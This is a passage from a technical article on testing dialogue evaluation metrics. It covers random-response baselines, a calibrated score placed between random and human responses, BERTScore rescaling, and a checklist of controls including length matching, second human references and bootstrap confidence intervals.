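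Cosine similarity between sentence embeddings separated real answers from random ones by a *d* of about 2, a very large difference, but no two models differed by as much as 0.1. BERTScore precision seemed to separate the models better, with a *d* of up to 0.63, but this difference was mostly due to length and fell to 0.09 when Krishnappa and colleagues adjusted for it.

There were no human ratings to show whether the five models differed in quality, so they may have been about equally good. Three language models used as judges gave the real answers an average of 4.1 to 4.6 out of 5 for relevance and the random ones 1.2, but their scores also differed little across the five models. The gap between the scores for real and random answers is some of the clearest evidence that current language-model judges can reject random answers to open-ended questions.

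### Placing a model between random and human responses

Random and human responses can also provide a scale for a metric's scores. Researchers can subtract the random score and divide by the distance between the random and human scores:

C = (model − random) / (human − random)

This calibrated score, C, is 0 for a model that scores the same as random responses and 1 for one that scores the same as people. *Centroid-based summarization of multiple documents* uses a similar baseline for summaries, the average score of all possible summaries of a given length. In its example of choosing two sentences out of four, the average is 0.732, so a summary that scored 0.73 would be no better than a random choice.

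The table applies the formula to the coherence scores that Csaky and colleagues reported for their unfiltered models.

| Test data | Human minus random | Model minus random | Calibrated score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DailyDialog, after 150 epochs | 0.072 | 0.037 | 0.51 |
| Cornell | 0.033 | 0.049 | 1.48 |
| Twitter | 0.039 | −0.036 | −0.92 |

The raw coherence scores of the Cornell and Twitter models are almost the same, at 0.671 and 0.659. After calibration, one is well above the human score, and the other is below the random score by almost as much as the human score is above it. The DailyDialog model would have had a calibrated score of only 0.11 at the point where it best predicted held-out replies.

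Calibration makes these anomalies easier to see but does not correct them. The Cornell model scored 1.48, higher than people, even though it gave nearly the same reply to many contexts. The metric's scale is therefore not meaningful for that model.

### When the calibrated score is unstable

A small gap between human and random responses magnifies every error. If each of the three averages has an independent standard error of *e*, the standard error of C is approximately

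(*e* / gap) × √(1 + C² + (1 − C)²)

On DailyDialog, *e* is about 0.0015 and the gap is 0.072, which gives a standard error of 0.026 and a 95% confidence interval from 0.46 to 0.56. With a gap of 0.01 and the same C, the interval would run from 0.15 to 0.87. Real intervals may be narrower, because some contexts raise or lower all three scores together, and these shared shifts cancel out.

C can also be misleading when random responses score higher than human ones. On distinct-1, random responses to DailyDialog had the most varied wording and the model's had the least, yet the model's C is 1.26, as if its responses were more varied than human ones. C therefore makes sense only for metrics that clearly score human responses above random ones.

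For reference-based metrics, the human score has to come from a second human response, because the ground-truth response automatically scores 1. In the study by Gupta and colleagues, second human responses averaged only 0.482 on vector extrema with one reference. If the formula used 1 as the human score, people's own responses would look poor. If it used 0.482, the best model, at 0.512, would score above people, which would correctly indicate a problem with the metric. Using a second response can also make the difference between the human and random scores very small, as is likely for BLEU with a single reference.

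C also assumes that equally good responses get the same score whoever wrote them. In *A Measure of the System Dependence of Automated Metrics*, von Däniken, Deriu and Cieliebak (2024) found that translation metrics don't treat all systems equally, and pointed out that correlation with human ratings doesn't test for this. If a dialogue metric overrates model-written text, calibration won't remove that bias.

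### What BERTScore's rescaling changes

BERTScore's developers also subtract a random baseline, but their purpose is different. Zhang, Kishore and colleagues (2019), in *BERTScore*, noticed that the metric's scores fell in a narrow range, which made them hard to read. For each language and embedding model, they paired random sentences from Common Crawl, a huge collection of web pages, to make a million unrelated pairs. The average score of these pairs is the baseline *b*, and the rescaled score is

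(score − *b*) / (1 − *b*)

If *b* is 0.80, two chatbots' average raw scores of 0.82 and 0.84 become 0.10 and 0.20. The difference is five times as large, but so is the spread of scores around each average, so the metric is no better at telling the two chatbots apart. Rankings and correlations with human ratings also stay the same, as the developers point out, so a random response that scored higher than a chatbot's before rescaling still does afterwards.

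Sentences from random web pages are also a weaker control than real responses to other contexts. Krishnappa and colleagues report scores that imply a baseline of about 0.82, but their random answers scored 0.84. The random answers came from the same models as the real ones and had the same style. Each answer also received its highest score against all the replies to a question, typically 14, which raises the scores of unrelated answers too.

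The choice of baseline makes a large difference to the rescaled score. Mistral 7B, one of the models, had a raw score of 0.856, which became 0.211 after the standard rescaling. Using the random answers' average as *b* would give 0.085 instead. The top of the scale is still an exact copy of a reference, so neither figure shows how close the model is to people. The calibrated score does use a human response, and BERTScore's rescaling doesn't change it because the subtraction and division cancel out.

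### How to test a dialogue metric

The controls detect different faults, so a thorough test needs several of them.

| Step | What it can detect |
| --- | --- |
| Publish the scoring code, its version and its settings | Errors in the program, and scores that other researchers can't reproduce |
| Score several draws of random responses | Scores that don't depend on relevance, and results due to a lucky draw |
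| Match the random responses to the model's in length | A preference for long or short responses |
| Score constant responses and copies of the context | High scores for stock phrases or repetition |
| Score a second human response | Low scores for good responses that differ from the reference |
| Compare scores with ratings, separately for the models | Agreement that comes only from easy comparisons |
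| Calculate confidence intervals | Differences too small to trust |

The first step should include scoring a few responses by hand, which would have exposed the smoothing in NLTK that gave an irrelevant reply a higher BLEU-4 than BLEU-1. The settings also include the word vectors and any frequency weights, since changing these can change an embedding score as much as switching chatbots can.

Repeated draws matter most for small test sets. If random coherence scores have a standard deviation of 0.14, the average from a single draw for 20 contexts will typically be off by about 0.03, which is nearly the whole gap between random and human responses on Cornell. Sato and colleagues saw a similar problem in a test where chatbots had to pick the right response from several candidates. They built 100 versions with different random wrong answers, and the results' agreement with human ratings depended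 strongly on which wrong answers were drawn.

Researchers can match for length by drawing, for each of the model's responses, a random human response with the same number of words. Length alone can have a large effect on scores. *Discrete Optimization for Unsupervised Sentence Summarization with Word-Level Extraction* (2020) scored "summaries" that copied the first words of the original sentence, and copying about 18 words instead of the usual eight raised ROUGE-1 by 4.2 points. Researchers can also shuffle the model's own responses among the contexts, as Krishnappa and colleagues did. Even if a model that gives the same reply everywhere beats random human responses, it can't beat its own shuffled ones.

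Researchers should choose the constant response using the training data, not the test references. If it scores higher than a chatbot, people should rate both before researchers conclude that the metric is wrong. Someone who did not write the references should write the second human response, and people should rate it too, to confirm that it is good.

The comparison with human ratings can also include controls. Translation researchers use "sentinel" metrics, which *Don't Sweat the Small Stuff* (2025) describes as trained metrics that receive only part of the information they need. One uses only the reference, so it gives every system's translation of a sentence the same score and can't tell good systems from bad ones. Yet it ranked 15th by one measure of agreement with people and 25th by others. It could agree with people only because some sentences are harder to translate than others. In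 dialogue, a metric that uses only the context would show whether differences in difficulty between contexts inflate a correlation in the same way.

A program can calculate confidence intervals by drawing contexts from the test set at random, allowing repeats, until it has as many as the original set. It keeps all the responses to a context together, recalculates every average and calibrated score, and repeats the process perhaps 1,000 times. The middle 95% of the results for each score form its interval. If the interval for the gap between the average scores of human and random responses includes zero, there isn't enough evidence that the metric scores them differently, and a calibrated score would be meaningless.
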